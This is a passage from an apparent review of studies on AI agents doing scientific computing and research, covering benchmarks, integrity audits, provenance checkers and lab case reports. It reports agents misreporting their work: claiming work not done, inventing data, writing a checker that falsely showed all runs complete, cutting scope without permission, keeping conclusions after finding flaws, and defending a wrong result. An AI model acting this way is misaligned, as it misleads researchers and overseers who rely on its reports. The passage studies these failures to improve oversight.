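Both sets of scores predate GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as state of the art in science and includes Terminal-Bench-Science among its results, so 30.0% is probably no longer the best score. On FEM-Bench, GPT-6 Astra got 82.4% of programs right without running them, compared with 68.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the best score on SWE-bench Science has probably risen too. If the remaining errors are shared misreadings, the gap between visible and hidden scores is likely to shrink more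 slowly than either benchmark's failure rate.

### Runs that finish and still fail

The best agent scored 34% overall on PRBench, the benchmark of physics papers. The overall score gives 60% of the weight to data accuracy and 30% to code. Qiu and colleagues counted a reproduction as a full success if it scored above 90% for understanding the method, writing the code, matching the data and completing the task. No agent achieved this on any of the 30 papers.

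Many of the failed programs still ran to the end. In a task on electromagnetic fields, the agent's scripts finished without an error but produced no output. In a task on short laser pulses, the program left out a step that reorders data before a Fourier transform. This shifted the pulse from time zero to −500 femtoseconds, outside the output's time range, so nearly every value in the file was zero.

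An assertion that the output exists and is not almost entirely zero would have stopped both. A third case is harder to detect. The agent had to calculate the structure of atomic nuclei with equations in which the particles and the forces on them depend on each other, but it solved a simpler equation with fixed forces. The total binding energies and sizes of the nuclei were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, while the benchmark allowed an error of 0.5 million. A researcher who checked only the total energy and the size might have accepted the program.

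Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never traced a strange or missing result back to its cause. They rarely tested a routine on a case with a known solution or compared intermediate values with known limits. They usually accepted the output and sometimes invented data. These agents date from early 2026, and newer ones probably do better. FEM-Bench's agents, for example, tested their programs, though often not well enough.

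### When completion requires evidence

Results were much more favourable in a later study, *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026). Hans and Bilionis had Codex with GPT-5.4 replicate four papers, three times each, without using the original authors' code. The papers use machine learning to solve equations from physics or discover them from data.

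The agent first lists the paper's computational claims as targets. For each target it must then record five things:

- the result its own code produced,
- the run that produced it,
- the code, settings and passages of the paper behind that run,
- a comparison with the paper's result,
- the place where the result appears in the final report.

Scripts check these records and reject direct copies of the paper's figures. The agent can't mark the replication complete until every target has accepted evidence. If it stops early, it gets a prepared message to reopen the workspace and continue.

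All 12 runs completed, in 1.2 to 13.0 hours, with all 158 targets matched. The perfect match rate is limited evidence of the agent's performance, because a run can't complete until all its targets match, and the agent chose the targets. For one paper, it listed eight targets in each of two runs and 25 in the third.

A separate check of the numbers provides better evidence. Hans and Bilionis took 13 numerical claims, set an error threshold for each, mostly based on the paper's reported accuracy, and checked the results of all three runs. Of the 39 results, 37 fell within the threshold. The other two had errors of 4.8% against a threshold of 1% and 16.4% against a threshold of 10%. The agent had marked both as matched because it also chose the rule for accepting each result. The evidence requirement therefore led to a complete record of both errors but did not prevent them.

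Results within the thresholds for success still varied a lot in accuracy. For one coefficient, the three runs had errors of 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%. The agent was also inconsistent about what to compare. For one paper, all three runs used the same type of acceptance rule for only five of 11 claims. Some runs required a numerical match for a claim, while others accepted a match in the general pattern.

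Several differences may explain why these agents did so much better than PRBench's. They used a newer model and could run jobs on a computing cluster, while PRBench's containers had 2 to 8 GB of memory. Three of the four papers are well known and date from 2016 and 2017, so the model may have learned about their methods in training. The fourth is by Bilionis and a colleague. The agents could also compare each result with the number in the paper and keep working until it matched, like the repair loop in the quantum-solver study that stopped only at the right answer. PRBench's agents also had the papers, but no rule required them to make this comparison.

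Hans and Bilionis did not run the agent without the evidence requirement, so their study can't show how much the requirement helped. It does show that an agent can reproduce most numerical results in papers of this kind, at least when the published values are available for comparison, which is valuable for checking old work.

### Where no reference exists

A hidden reference takes a lot of work to produce because someone has to solve the problem first. Terminal-Bench received 920 proposals for its 70 tasks. More than 20 research groups contributed to PRBench, and experts reproduced every paper before an agent tried it. The tasks that remain have answers that experts agree on, and their descriptions are often more exact than a researcher's first request to an agent. FEM-Bench, for example, specifies the order of the numbers in each array.

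Researchers with a new problem can sometimes build a partial reference, such as an exact solution for a simple case or an established program that handles part of the problem, but it covers only that case or part. Claude Fable 5.1's first program for the rubber-like material matched an exact solution almost perfectly but was wrong under other loads.

Comparison with a reference implementation also can't reveal errors in data that both programs use. For the hospital-stay script, a correct reference would expose the faulty subtraction (defect 2), and it would expose the selection before the split (defect 3) if that changed the score by more than the tolerance. But both programs would read the same mixed units (defect 4) and produce the same wrong answer.

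## Audits of finished research by agents

An auditor can check whether a paper's claims follow from what the agent ran, even when nobody knows the answer to the research question. This requires a complete record of what the agent produced, including the paper, code, logs and result files. Such an audit can also find errors that tests of the code miss, such as a paper misreporting the output of a correct program.

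### Fifteen follow-up papers and three gates

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) audited 135 agent projects. They recruited ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, who proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers as tasks. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published any of these follow-ups. One task is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. About half the tasks are exploratory like this one, so the agent must first decide which experiment would answer the question.

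Nine agents attempted every task. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a full list of the conditions that the follow-up had to meet. There was no time limit, and the researchers relaunched an agent up to five times so that it could review and improve its work. Each submission then faced three gates:

1. **Integrity:** the paper must describe what the agent really did, and its numbers must trace to the logs.
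2. **Completeness:** the submission must contain every required file and record.
3. **Sufficiency:** the work must meet the scientist's own standard for a successful follow-up.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged the submissions. It read the files and answered a list of specific questions for each gate, grading every submission four times. A submission passed a question if it passed in at least three gradings, and it passed a gate only if it passed all of that gate's questions.

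| Agent | Passed integrity (of 15) | Passed completeness | Passed sufficiency | Integrity questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 0 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0 | 0 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 90.4% |
| Each of the six others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54–67% |

Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed the integrity gate and none passed all three gates. The integrity gate is very strict because a submission must pass every one of about 18 questions. An agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass the gate only 15% of the time. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the questions, 13 submissions from GPT-6 Astra passed, as did nine each from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents still had no passing submissions, so the gate's strictness does not explain their failures.

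The newer agents had more submissions that passed the integrity gate than their predecessors. The count rose from none for Claude Opus 5 to four for Opus 5.5, and from six to 11 for OpenAI's agents. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the benchmark in *Beyond fabrication* and found that longer runs had lower integrity scores, but this link disappeared once they accounted for the agent and the task.

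### Code that departs from the described method

Lee and colleagues sorted the 114 integrity failures into overlapping categories. In 90 submissions the paper and the code disagreed, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the paper claimed work the agent had not done. Outright cheating was much rarer, and only two submissions presented typed-in results as computed.

The judge's written reasons, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined, show that the disagreements vary a lot in importance. One paper reported ten random seeds (independent repetitions) when the agent had run nine. Another reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. A third described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied. The third is the most harmful, because a reader would credit the result to something that played no part in it.

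Departures from the described method and untraceable numbers require different checks. If the simulation leaves out a term that the paper describes, every number in the paper may still match a recorded output, so the auditor has to compare the text with the code. An untraceable number can appear even when the code is correct, and a program can detect it by searching the result files for that number.

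Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, observed how such departures begin. They gave four machine-learning projects to agents built on 2025 models, and three failed. One of the failed projects was supposed to combine two published methods for planning ahead in a simulated environment. The run hit its computing limits after 1% of the training steps, and the agent rewrote the script around a simpler method, which it called "vastly more efficient". The new script may well run to the end, but it tests a different idea. Trehan and Chopra call this kind of change "implementation drift". Their coding agent often treated a long running time as an error to fix.

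Newer agents also reduce the scope of their projects. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found that in 21 the agent had done this without permission. In 58, it had accepted weak evidence that the work was complete or correct. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but its launch script scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the original plan, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started.

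In 34 of the 64 records, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and wrote the paper anyway. Zhou cites a similar finding by Fei and colleagues from 800 agent runs. In 82.5% of the analyses, the agent found a flaw when reviewing its own work but reported the conclusion unchanged. Self-review is therefore of limited use unless something forces the agent to act on it.

In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a system designed to limit drift. They reason that an agent that controls both the experiment and its report can depart from the plan in ways that are hard to detect afterwards. A separate program therefore gives the agent one planned experiment at a time. Another agent compares the proposed steps with the research plan before they run, and fixed checks then test whether the output is complete. The system wrote 166 machine-learning papers, and volunteers reviewed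 140 of them. Integrity problems were still among the recurring weaknesses despite these controls.

### How a provenance check works

A provenance check tests whether a reported number can be traced to a recorded output. In AutoResearchClaw, the check that Liu and colleagues built has four steps:

1. During the experiments, the system stores every value they produce in a registry. It files the values by experimental condition and keeps each condition's mean, standard deviation and individual runs.
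2. Before the writing agent starts, the system fills the results tables directly from the registry. The agent can read the registry but can't change it.
3. When the draft is finished, a program extracts every number and looks for it among the registered values for the same condition.
4. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match, the program rejects the draft. In other sections it replaces the number with a visible placeholder.

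Liu and colleagues tested the system with and without this check on ten topics, keeping the best of three attempts at each. Removing the check raised the number of papers good enough for acceptance from three to five, but three of those five contained values that appeared in no measurement record. Invented results can therefore raise a paper's quality score.

Zhou's astrophysics system applies a similar rule to every report that one agent passes to another. An agent can finish its task only by submitting its report to a validator, which accepts a number in three cases:

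- The number appears in the cited output of a tool from the approved toolkit.
- The number appears in the original research request.
- The report gives the number's location in a cited paper.

The validator also compares a fingerprint of each cited output with the one on record, which would reveal any later change to the file. It does not accept numbers from web pages, from commands the agent typed itself, from failed runs or from synthetic data. It returns rejected reports to the agent with the reasons.

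This rule can exclude useful results. In one run, an agent calculated two polarisation values with hand-typed commands because the toolkit had no suitable tool, and the final report listed both as not measured. Excluding them was probably right, because the calculation had skipped the background subtraction. The rule for cited papers is much weaker. Text extracted from PDF files is unreliable, so the validator doesn't compare the number with the paper's text. An agent could therefore cite a real page for a number that isn't on it.

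A statement can also be wrong even when it links to a source. Kosmos, a research system that Zhou mentions, links every statement in its reports to an analysis or a paper, but independent scientists judged only 79.4% of 102 such statements accurate. Zhou acknowledges a related gap in the validator, which checks that a number appears somewhere in the cited output but not that the agent took it from the right place.

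### Real numbers with the wrong label

Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions and traced each one by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, the agent's files supported 158, while 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. Only six were missing from the files. Some of those came from earlier literature, and others may be values the agent calculated while writing and never saved.

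After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real values with the wrong label. Their weighted figures also imply that roughly a quarter to a third of the numbers in these papers lacked support. Here are some of the mislabelled ones:

| What the paper reports | What the number is in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| A relative error of 0.045 | The standard deviation of a different experiment |
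| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline method |
| An error of 0.144 for the control | The error of a version that was not the control |
| An overhead factor of 1.57 | The 1.57 seconds that one step took |
| A result of 0.1000 for an encoder | A setting in a training profile |

In the last case, the value 0.1000 occurs 24 times in the agent's files, so a check that only searches for the number will wrongly accept it. Such checks accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in the samples.

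AutoResearchClaw's registry should stop this error because it holds results, not settings. Filing values by condition should also stop the agent from reporting the baseline's score as the new method's. However, the registry stores each condition's standard deviation and individual runs alongside its mean, and Liu and colleagues do not describe a check that the text labels these values correctly. A paper that reported the standard deviation as the mean could therefore pass.

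Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that compares the words around a number with the words attached to the stored value:

1. It extracts each number from the paper with the surrounding text or, in a table, with the row label, column header and caption.
2. It lists every value in the machine-written result files, along with the file name and the labels that lead to the value. It ignores code and the agent's own notes.
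3. It finds the stored values that round to the reported number.
4. It scores each match by the words that the two descriptions share.
5. It repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers as decoys. It certifies the original only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set attached to the stored value, the score is

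s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|).

One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`, scored the match 0.38 and certified the reported number. The best match for the encoder's 0.1000 was the training setting, which scored 0.11. The checker correctly did not certify the encoder's number, but the score was almost high enough for it to do so.

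A check based on shared words can still accept a mislabelled number. Suppose a study of hospital stays compares a linear model with a decision tree, and the paper reports the tree's error as the "mean squared error" of the "linear model". Those phrases contain five words. If the stored value has the labels `tree`, `test` and `mean_squared_error`, the two sets share three words out of seven, and the score is 3/√(7 × 5), or 0.51. The correct entry, labelled `linear` instead of `tree`, would have scored 4/√(6 × 5), or 0.73. But the checker scores only entries whose value matches the reported number, so it would never score the correct entry and would probably certify the tree's error as the linear model's.

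A reliable link would need to give each number an exact identifier specifying the model, dataset, metric, statistic and run. A program could then insert the value into the text, so the agent never retypes it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting values from result files for this reason, and AutoResearchClaw already does so for its tables. Even then, the link can't show whether the value was computed correctly.

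### How far to trust the checker

Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified in the hand-labelled samples, 78 (92%) had the right source. However, it found only a little over a third of the supported numbers, and most of the numbers it did not certify were supported. A person should therefore review uncertified numbers before anyone treats them as errors.

Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised nearly all of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Of the 129 numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used for tuning, 52 passed both methods, and 51 of those were right. It seems best to accept the numbers that pass both methods and send the rest to a person.

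Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 99 submissions. On average it certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8% and 17% for each of the other agents. They attribute this gap to differences in how traceable the agents' numbers are, because in the labelled samples the checker found about half of the supported numbers both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents.

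This explanation can't be complete. If the checker was as precise as usual when it certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, it must have found at least about 70% of the supported ones, well above its overall rate. So some of the gap probably comes from clearer labels in the OpenAI agents' files. The GPT-6 Astra figure is also based on only four submissions.

The official judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity highly, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. Only two or three of the judge's questions per submission are about tracing numbers, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that it examines the main results and skips the rest. They read 14 of the uncertified numbers. Some were supported but appeared in sentences with many other numbers, and others were in no file.

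### What research systems release

Outsiders can do such audits only if developers release the records they need. In an August 2026 survey of 24 research systems, Ding and colleagues found that 20 (83%) had released their code, but only nine (38%) had released random seeds or execution traces (records of what the system did during a run). Either was enough to count, so fewer than nine may have released both.

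One person classified the systems in the survey. A second person checked ten systems, using only the papers' abstracts, and agreed with 90% of the judgements about released material. Nobody tested whether the released code still runs, so the share of systems with usable code may be well below 83%.

An auditor who has an agent's code but not its traces can repeat an experiment but can't see how many others the agent ran and discarded. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case from InnovationEval, a study by the research institute Epoch AI. Agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection briefly or not at all. When the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

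Telling an agent to keep records is also not enough. The instructions in *Into the Unknown* listed every required file, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation and a training log for each random seed. Even so, 128 of the 135 submissions had missing or inadequate records.

### Errors of the judge and the choice of tasks

Lee and colleagues compared their judge with the scientists who had set the tasks. The scientists read anonymised papers by three of the agents and listed their criticisms. The judge's verdicts matched all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal. Its questions covered nearly all of the major weaknesses the scientists raised, and its verdicts matched theirs on about four-fifths of those.

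The judge's agreement with the scientists' criticisms is good evidence that it detects real faults. It provides little evidence about false alarms, because the comparison started from those criticisms and a judge that flagged everything would also have matched them. The scientists also weren't asked whether the papers' numbers matched the logs, so the integrity verdicts behind the figure of 21 out of 135 had no direct human check in that study.

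A different judge would probably have produced a different figure. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same questions, it passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six.

| Developer of the agent | Submissions | Questions failed by GPT-6 Astra | Questions failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
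| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, even though one of them, GPT-6 Astra, was grading its own papers along with everyone else's. The Claude judge found even fewer faults in the OpenAI agents' work than GPT-6 Astra did, so favouritism is unlikely to explain their lead. The Claude judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with so few submissions the difference between groups could be chance. Nobody resolved the disagreements between the two judges, so it's unclear which is more accurate.

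Both judges also compare the agent's paper with the agent's own records. This is a weak test when the experiment itself is faulty, as in AutoResearchClaw's run with eight identical zeros.

The choice of tasks also limits the results. All 15 are computational, and each comes from a scientist who was willing to take part and picked a follow-up worth publishing. Agents might do better on more routine work. The results also lack a human comparison, so we don't know how often a researcher's paper would pass every integrity question. People do make reporting errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of about 250,000 statistical results in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. A useful next step would be to put human projects, with their code and logs, through the same three gates.

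## Reports from laboratories and surveys of researchers

Researchers also report errors from their own work with agents, on problems that weren't designed as tests. These reports can show that an error occurs and how someone found it, but not how often it occurs, because researchers choose which projects to write up and can't report errors that nobody notices.

### Eight pieces of research software

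*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, July 2026) describes how eight groups used agents to maintain, speed up or rewrite research software, mostly for genetics. Several groups rewrote old programs in Rust, a programming language designed for speed and safe use of memory.

| Software | What the agents did | Reported result | What the output had to match |
|---|---|---|---|
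| MHCflurry: predicts which protein fragments immune cells can detect | Replaced the neural-network library | Same predictions within small tolerances | Predictions of the old version |
| rustar-aligner: finds where RNA fragments belong in a genome | Rewrote an older program, STAR | 99.8% agreement | Output of STAR |
| RustQC: checks the quality of RNA data | Combined 15 tools into one | Over 60 times faster | Output of the 15 tools |
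| HelixForge: inserts known mutations into real genetic data | Redesigned the process for graphics processors | About 60 times faster | The requested mutations |
| hifiasm: assembles genomes | Sped up the slowest steps | 25% less time on synthetic data, 15% on human data | The original's ordering of DNA fragments |
| cyvcf2: reads files of genetic variants | Modernised installation and releases | Easier maintenance | Existing tests |
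| bayesm: models consumer choice | Rewrote the main functions | 2.3 to 9.5 times faster | Averages from the original |
| HI.SIM: simulates DNA sequencing | Made many small optimisations | 31% less time | Exactly the original's output |

Nearly every project had an older program or an existing set of tests as an oracle, which new research usually lacks. In seven of the eight projects, people also chose the test data and decided how closely the output had to match. In HI.SIM, the agent built the tests. This was fairly safe because the output had to be identical, although the match was checked only on inputs the agent chose.

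The largest speed gains don't come from like-for-like comparisons. The baseline for RustQC is the total time for 15 tools run one after another, many of which read the same large file, while RustQC reads it once. HelixForge ran on a powerful graphics processor, while its predecessor ran on ordinary ones. The choice of language can also matter less than it seems. Philip Ewels, who led the work on RustQC, made the tool FastQC three times faster by rewriting it in Rust, and later got the same gain in the original Java version.

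OpenAI sells Codex, one of the agents discussed, and its staff conceived and coordinated the report and wrote the first draft. They also wrote the hifiasm and HI.SIM cases alone and co-wrote the bayesm case. Li and colleagues did not reproduce every benchmark, and they collected the cases after the work was done, so abandoned projects are probably under-represented. The speed figures would therefore benefit from outside confirmation. The reported errors are easier to believe, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), acknowledges that agents often expressed confidence in work with clear errors.

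### Errors behind near-perfect agreement

The rustar-aligner team compared their program with STAR on 10,000 RNA fragments from yeast. Leaving aside legitimately random choices, the two agreed on 99.8% of them. The comparison covered five fields of each output record, including the fragment's position in the genome, but not the quality scores that a sequencing machine gives to each letter it reads. Text files of sequencing data encode these scores by adding 33, and the scores in rustar-aligner's output were exactly 33 too high, which doubled the reported average quality. The team found the error only when they ran the program inside a complete analysis pipeline, which also revealed missing fields that distorted later estimates of gene activity.

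Reaching 99.8% agreement had also required a change in method. The agents stalled at about 90% because several bugs overlapped, so fixing any one of them made the test results worse, and the agents then undid the fix. A repair loop that keeps only improvements can't get past this point. The team let the agent add debugging output to STAR itself, traced single fragments through both programs to where they diverged, and accepted temporarily worse scores.

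In Ewels's work on RustQC, the agent usually noticed small numerical differences from the original tools but called them acceptable and declared the work finished. He relied on an automatic comparison that the agent could not overrule, rather than reading the code line by line. The first version took days, and matching the output of the original tools took another month.

Checks can also be wrong. In HelixForge, a check indicated that the program treated the two strands of DNA unequally. The agents changed the program, but the fault was in how the check selected its data. An agent that treats every failed test as a bug in the code will sometimes damage correct code.

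### Correct averages and a wrong covariance

The bayesm case contains the clearest example of a wrong result that passes a sensible check. bayesm estimates consumers' preferences from their choices. Its main model gives each person their own preferences, which vary around a population average, so it has to estimate both the averages and the covariance, which describes how much preferences vary and which ones go together.

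No simple formula gives these estimates, so the program uses a sampler, which draws thousands of plausible sets of values for the researcher to summarise. Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Andrew Ho of OpenAI had agents rewrite bayesm's samplers and then add a newer type, NUTS, which the original package lacks. They compared the population averages from NUTS with those from the existing sampler. The largest gap was below 0.1 standard deviations, and a gap of more than 0.25 would have counted as a failure.

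The averages were right, but at least one covariance parameter was biased because the sampler constructed the path between successive draws incorrectly. For example, people's liking for a larger camera screen might follow a normal distribution with an average of 1, where negative values mean dislike. About 2% of people would dislike the larger screen if the standard deviation were 0.5, and about 16% would if it were 1. Checking only the average would not reveal this difference, though it might change a camera maker's plans.

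Bai and Ho found the bias with a method called simulation-based calibration:

1. Draw a "true" parameter value from the prior, the distribution that the model assumes before it sees any data.
2. Simulate a dataset using that value.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated data.
4. Record where the true value ranks among the sampler's draws.
5. Repeat this hundreds of times and plot the ranks.

If the sampler is correct, then for any given dataset the true value and the sampler's draws all come from the same distribution. With L independent draws, the true value is equally likely to take any of the L + 1 positions, so

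P(rank = r) = 1/(L + 1) for r = 0, 1, …, L.

With 99 draws, the true value should land in each of the 100 possible positions 1% of the time. If the draws are systematically too low, the true value will rank near the top too often. The plot sloped to one side for the faulty sampler and was approximately flat after the repair.

This check doesn't need a reference program or a known answer to the research question, so it also works for new models. It takes a lot of computing. Bai and Ho ran each sampler 500 to 1,000 times. The check tests only whether the sampler solves the model correctly, so a badly chosen model of consumers would pass.

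The first test problem was too regular to reveal another fault in the same code. The sampler should take large steps for parameters with a wide range of plausible values and small steps for the others. The code did the reverse because it used one divided by the variance instead of the variance. In the first test model, all the parameters had similar ranges, so an automatic adjustment of the overall step size compensated for the mistake. In another model, one parameter had a range about nine times as wide as the others, and the sampler barely moved along it. The finite element programs that worked on a perfect cube but failed on a distorted one had a similar weakness.

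The agents also rewrote HART, an extension of bayesm that lets preferences depend on people's characteristics in more complicated ways. The new version's predictions correlated at 0.991 with the original's, but 11 of its 14 average coefficients were outside the tolerance. Correlation is a poor test of agreement because it ignores constant shifts and changes of scale. Bai and Ho used GPT-5.2 for the rewrite and expect newer models to need less supervision.

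### An omission copied from a paper

In the bayesm case, the original package was a reliable reference for the functions it contained. Agents often have only a published description to follow, which may be incomplete. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, by Chaitanya Bhave and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, gives an example from May 2026 involving TMAP8. This program simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion power plant.

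A researcher asked Claude Code to reproduce a 2015 experiment in which tritium escaped from a heated ceramic. Radiation had damaged the ceramic, and the defects act as traps that hold tritium. Heating repairs the defects, which releases whatever they held. If T is the amount of trapped tritium, the correct equation has the form

dT/dt = (newly trapped) − aT − kT,

where a is the rate at which tritium escapes from intact traps and k is the rate at which the traps disappear. The agent left out the last term. In its version the traps vanished but the tritium inside them stayed trapped, so the program overestimated the trapped amount. The 2015 paper had the same gap, which Bhave and colleagues describe in one place as an ambiguity and in another as an omission.

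Comparing the code with the paper could not have exposed this error, because the agent had copied the paper's description faithfully. A second agent or a human reviewer who only compared the two would also have missed it. Catching the omission requires someone to reason about the physics independently of the paper. In this case, human reviewers and further tests caught it.

A simple limiting case would also have exposed the error. If tritium can neither enter nor leave an intact trap, only the repair of defects matters. The number of traps then falls as e^(−kt), and the trapped tritium should fall with it. In the faulty version the trapped tritium stays constant, so it eventually exceeds the number of traps. An assertion that the number of empty traps can't be negative would then stop the run.

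The experimental data were an independent test, but possibly a weak one for this term, because in the corrected model few defects disappear below about 750 kelvin, and tritium release is already declining by that temperature. The researchers later adjusted eight parameters to fit the measurements, which reduced the error from 23.1% to 9.2%. Such fitting is normal, but if a term is missing, the other parameters can partly compensate and the fit may still look good.

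In a second project, on deuterium in tungsten, Codex had to read data points off a published graph. It ignored some points and invented others without indicating any uncertainty, so the researchers had to extract the data by hand. Plotting the extracted points over the original graph is an easy way to check for such errors.

Bhave and colleagues still consider the agents worthwhile. One such task took about six hours, while a similar one had previously taken four to five days, though they stress that this was not a controlled comparison. They also found that the agents overlooked written instructions in long sessions. For rules that must always be followed, such as saving the session log, they recommend a script that runs automatically whenever someone submits code.

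### False summits and silent drift

In *False Summit and Silent Drift*, Chiang and He (2026) studied what happens when the user, unlike the TMAP8 team, can't recognise bad physics. The lead researcher had a background in electrical engineering and had never taken a course in fluid mechanics or used MOOSE, the simulation framework that TMAP8 runs on. The task was to simulate the growth of graphene, a one-atom-thick layer of carbon, from methane flowing through a hot tube.

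The researcher worked with Codex and Claude Code, each with and without a short list of physical requirements taken from the literature. The four combinations took 71 prompts in total. The simulation never converged when the researcher asked for all of it at once, so the researcher built it in six stages and set a numerical test for each.

Chiang and He call the first kind of failure a "false summit", a simulation that converges and looks plausible but contains the wrong physics. In one example the methane appeared to be used up near the copper surface where graphene grows, as a real reaction would use it up. The cause was a term in the transport equation. Let ρ be the density of the gas, u its velocity and Y the fraction of it that is methane. Without any reaction Y should be the same everywhere, and in a steady flow the correct term is then

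∇·(ρuY) = Y ∇·(ρu) = 0,

because the same mass of gas enters and leaves every small region. Both agents left out the density and used ∇·(uY), which equals Y ∇·u. The gas heats up from 300 to 1,273 kelvin and expands about fourfold, so ∇·u is far from zero, and the leftover term removes methane that nothing has consumed. In one version of the fault, the methane fraction fell to 27% of its starting value.

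The remedy is to switch off all reactions and see whether the methane still disappears. A beginner can run this test without knowing which equation is wrong.

The other failure, "silent drift", is a wrong value that passes unnoticed from one stage to the next. Codex set the speed of the gas entering the tube at 14.6 metres per second, when it should have been 3.45. The error survived 13 more prompts. The test for that stage required the speed in the middle of the tube to be twice the speed at the inlet, and this ratio is the same for any inlet speed. (Even the ratio needs care. It is 2 for a round tube but 1.5 for flow between flat plates, which is closer to the final two-dimensional model.)

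A hand calculation would have revealed the error immediately. The gas flow is 100.5 cubic centimetres per minute under standard conditions. At the tube's low pressure and 300 kelvin, the same flow is about 1,750 cubic centimetres per second. Dividing this by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres gives a speed of 345 centimetres per second.

In a third episode, asking the agent for an explanation made matters worse. In Claude's model, graphene covered the surface within half a second, which Chiang and He estimate is roughly 200 times too fast. That factor is rough because their published parameters imply times from about 90 seconds to half an hour, but half a second is much too fast for any of them. When the researcher questioned the result, Claude defended it three times with increasingly elaborate arguments about the relative speed of reactions and gas transport. The causes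 of the error included an inverted formula for the gas density.

The list of requirements reduced the prompts needed for the last stage from 23 to 2 with Codex and from 11 to 4 with Claude. One of the requirements was the correct form of the transport term, so the reduction mainly shows how much time an agent saves once someone knows where the likely error is. The comparison of the two agents is weak evidence about either, because the study follows a single beginner, who classified the failures as they arose, and the version of GPT changed partway through.

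### The same mistake in independent runs

Comparing an agent's repeated attempts can reveal errors without a reference, but *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) shows how this can fail. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data from a published study of 7,802 eyes with a retinal disease. They used three versions of the product (Chat, Code and Cowork) and ran every task three times in separate sessions. Eighteen of the 27 runs involved carrying out an analysis, and 17 of those finished.

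In nine runs the agent received only the aims and wrote its own analysis plan. One aim was to measure how long eyes took to reach good vision, defined as 70 letters on a chart. The original study included 5,978 eyes in this analysis. All six runs with Chat and Code included 5,794, because their code used a strict inequality where the original allowed equality, which excluded 184 eyes exactly on the boundary. One of the three Cowork runs did the same, so a majority vote among the nine runs would have chosen the wrong number.

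The error had little effect on the main result in this case. The median time to good vision was 2.03 to 2.04 years in all the completed runs, so a reader could not tell from it that 3% of the eyes were missing. In another dataset, the cases on the boundary might matter much more.

The other nine runs received a detailed plan. Eight finished, and seven of those avoided the repeated error of starting with the wrong number of eyes. The plan also excluded the number of injections from the main statistical model and explained why, but some runs included it anyway. The count grows during treatment and partly reflects how the eye is doing, so including it can absorb some of the effect the model should measure. In the original study, every five additional letters of vision at the start raised the rate of reaching good vision by 43%. Four of the eight runs found an increase of only 22% to 26%, and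 the other four were close to the original.

In one run, faulty code divided the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This inflated a measure of how well the model ranks patients from 0.749 to 0.867 and reversed the direction of an effect. The reversal should have aroused suspicion, but the agent presented it as a finding, writing in its summary that better vision at the start was "paradoxically" linked to losing good vision sooner.

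The published analysis that served as the reference did not account for patients who contributed both eyes, and some of its variables violated an assumption of the statistical model. None of the agent's original runs tested that assumption, though the agent ran such diagnostics in 17 of 18 cases when the researchers later asked for them. As with the tritium paper, an agent that matched the published analysis exactly would have scored perfectly while repeating its faults.

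When asked separately, the model could also retrieve the published figures, including the 5,978 eyes, possibly through a web search, but it never compared them with its own count. The study covers one dataset and one model that is no longer the strongest, so its error rates are weak evidence about current agents. The repetition of errors across runs is the more important finding, because rerunning a model reveals only the errors that vary between runs. Comparing different models should work better, as long as they don't tend to make the same errors.

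### What researchers say they check

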